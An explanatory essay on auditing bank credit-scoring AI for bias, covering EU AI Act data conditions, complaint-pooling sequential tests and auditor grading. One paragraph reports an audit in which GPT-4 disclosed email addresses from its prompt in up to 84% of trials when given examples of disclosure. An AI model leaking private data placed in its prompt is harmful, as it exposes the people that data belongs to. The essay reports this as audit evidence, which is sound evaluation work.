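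The AI Act's exception for using sensitive data to detect bias has six conditions, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Other data, including artificial or anonymized records, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organization must limit reuse, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. The 2026 amendment extended this permission from providers of high-risk systems to deployers and to other AI systems, but it does not require the newly covered organizations to test for bias.

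The conditions protect applicants but also make the results harder to check. Outside researchers could not repeat the analysis on the same records, and neither could the bank once the records were deleted. Age and sex are not on the list of sensitive data, so they are easier to test, which may reinforce the habit of testing little else.

### Pooling complaints to find group harm

A refused applicant rarely knows whether the bank treated similar applicants the same way. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining individual complaints about one system to find groups that it harms more often. The method compares each group's share of complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. The ratio of these shares equals the group's relative risk of harm multiplied by its relative readiness to complain.

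Suppose people aged 25 or under make up 10% of the bank's applicants and file 20% of the complaints, twice their share of applicants. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average applicant, their risk of harm is at least 1.6 times the average (2 / 1.25). The bank cannot learn the 1.25 figure from the complaints, so it has to estimate or assume it.

Complaints arrive one at a time, and a bank that ran an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually get a false alarm by chance. One method that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose the bank will tolerate a ratio of up to 2, so young applicants may file up to 20% of complaints. The bank starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 for each complaint from a young applicant and by 0.9 for each complaint from anyone else. If the young file exactly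 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and the stake does not tend to grow.

If the bank monitors ten groups and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, it raises the alarm when a group's stake reaches 200 (10 / 0.05). If young people file 40% of complaints, their stake would typically reach 200 after about 75 complaints. The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

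Dai and colleagues tested the approach on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, an American database of vaccine side effects, in the order they arrived in 2021, and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With a tolerated ratio of 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 between 22 February and 28 March, after 34 to 69 reports. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 to 530 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

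This is good evidence that a few dozen reports can be enough, though the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and health professionals and manufacturers must report to VAERS. A doctor can also diagnose myocarditis, whereas a refused applicant usually cannot tell whether the bank misjudged her.

A second test used mortgage decisions and again identified groups known to suffer discrimination. Dai and colleagues had to assume how applicants would report bad decisions, so the result is better evidence for the statistical method than for any prediction about who would actually complain.

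A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of fairness. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but its members are half as likely to complain when harmed, its share of complaints will look normal. Because the method compares groups, it would also miss a fault like Robodebt's if the fault harmed every group equally. The bank should also monitor the total number of complaints.

### Costs and objections

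Banks that buy a model may never see its formula or training data. They can still test its scores on their own applicants, but Article 27 lets deployers rely on a provider's existing assessment "in similar cases". A bank that interprets "similar" broadly could rely on results from another bank's customers, and those results may not hold for its own applicants.

Small lenders have more difficulty collecting enough records. If a lender receives 2,000 applications a year and 140 come from creditworthy young people, it needs almost ten years to collect the 1,370 in the example. Several lenders could pool their records, but a good average could then hide a bad result at one of them.

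The best argument for a public benchmark is that it tests every model on the same data. On their own data, two banks that use the same model may find different gaps between groups because different people apply to them. But standards bodies seem to be moving towards tailored tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

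Auditors add another source of variation when they turn measurements into grades. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) explain that their audit firm grades systems by the worst result instead of the average. In their example, GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its prompt in 0%, 51% or 84% of trials, depending on how many examples of disclosure the prompt contained, and got the lowest grade, E. The average, 45%, would have hidden how easily the safeguard failed. The paper describes these benchmark figures as a proxy for a live audit. The firm publishes its thresholds for this example but keeps most others private, so outsiders cannot tell whether another auditor would have given the same grades.

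A financial supervisor could make banks easier to compare by sending the same invented applications to all of them. It could change the applications every year, so that developers could not fit their models to the test. The results would show whether each bank treats similar applicants alike, but not which of the people it refuses would have repaid.
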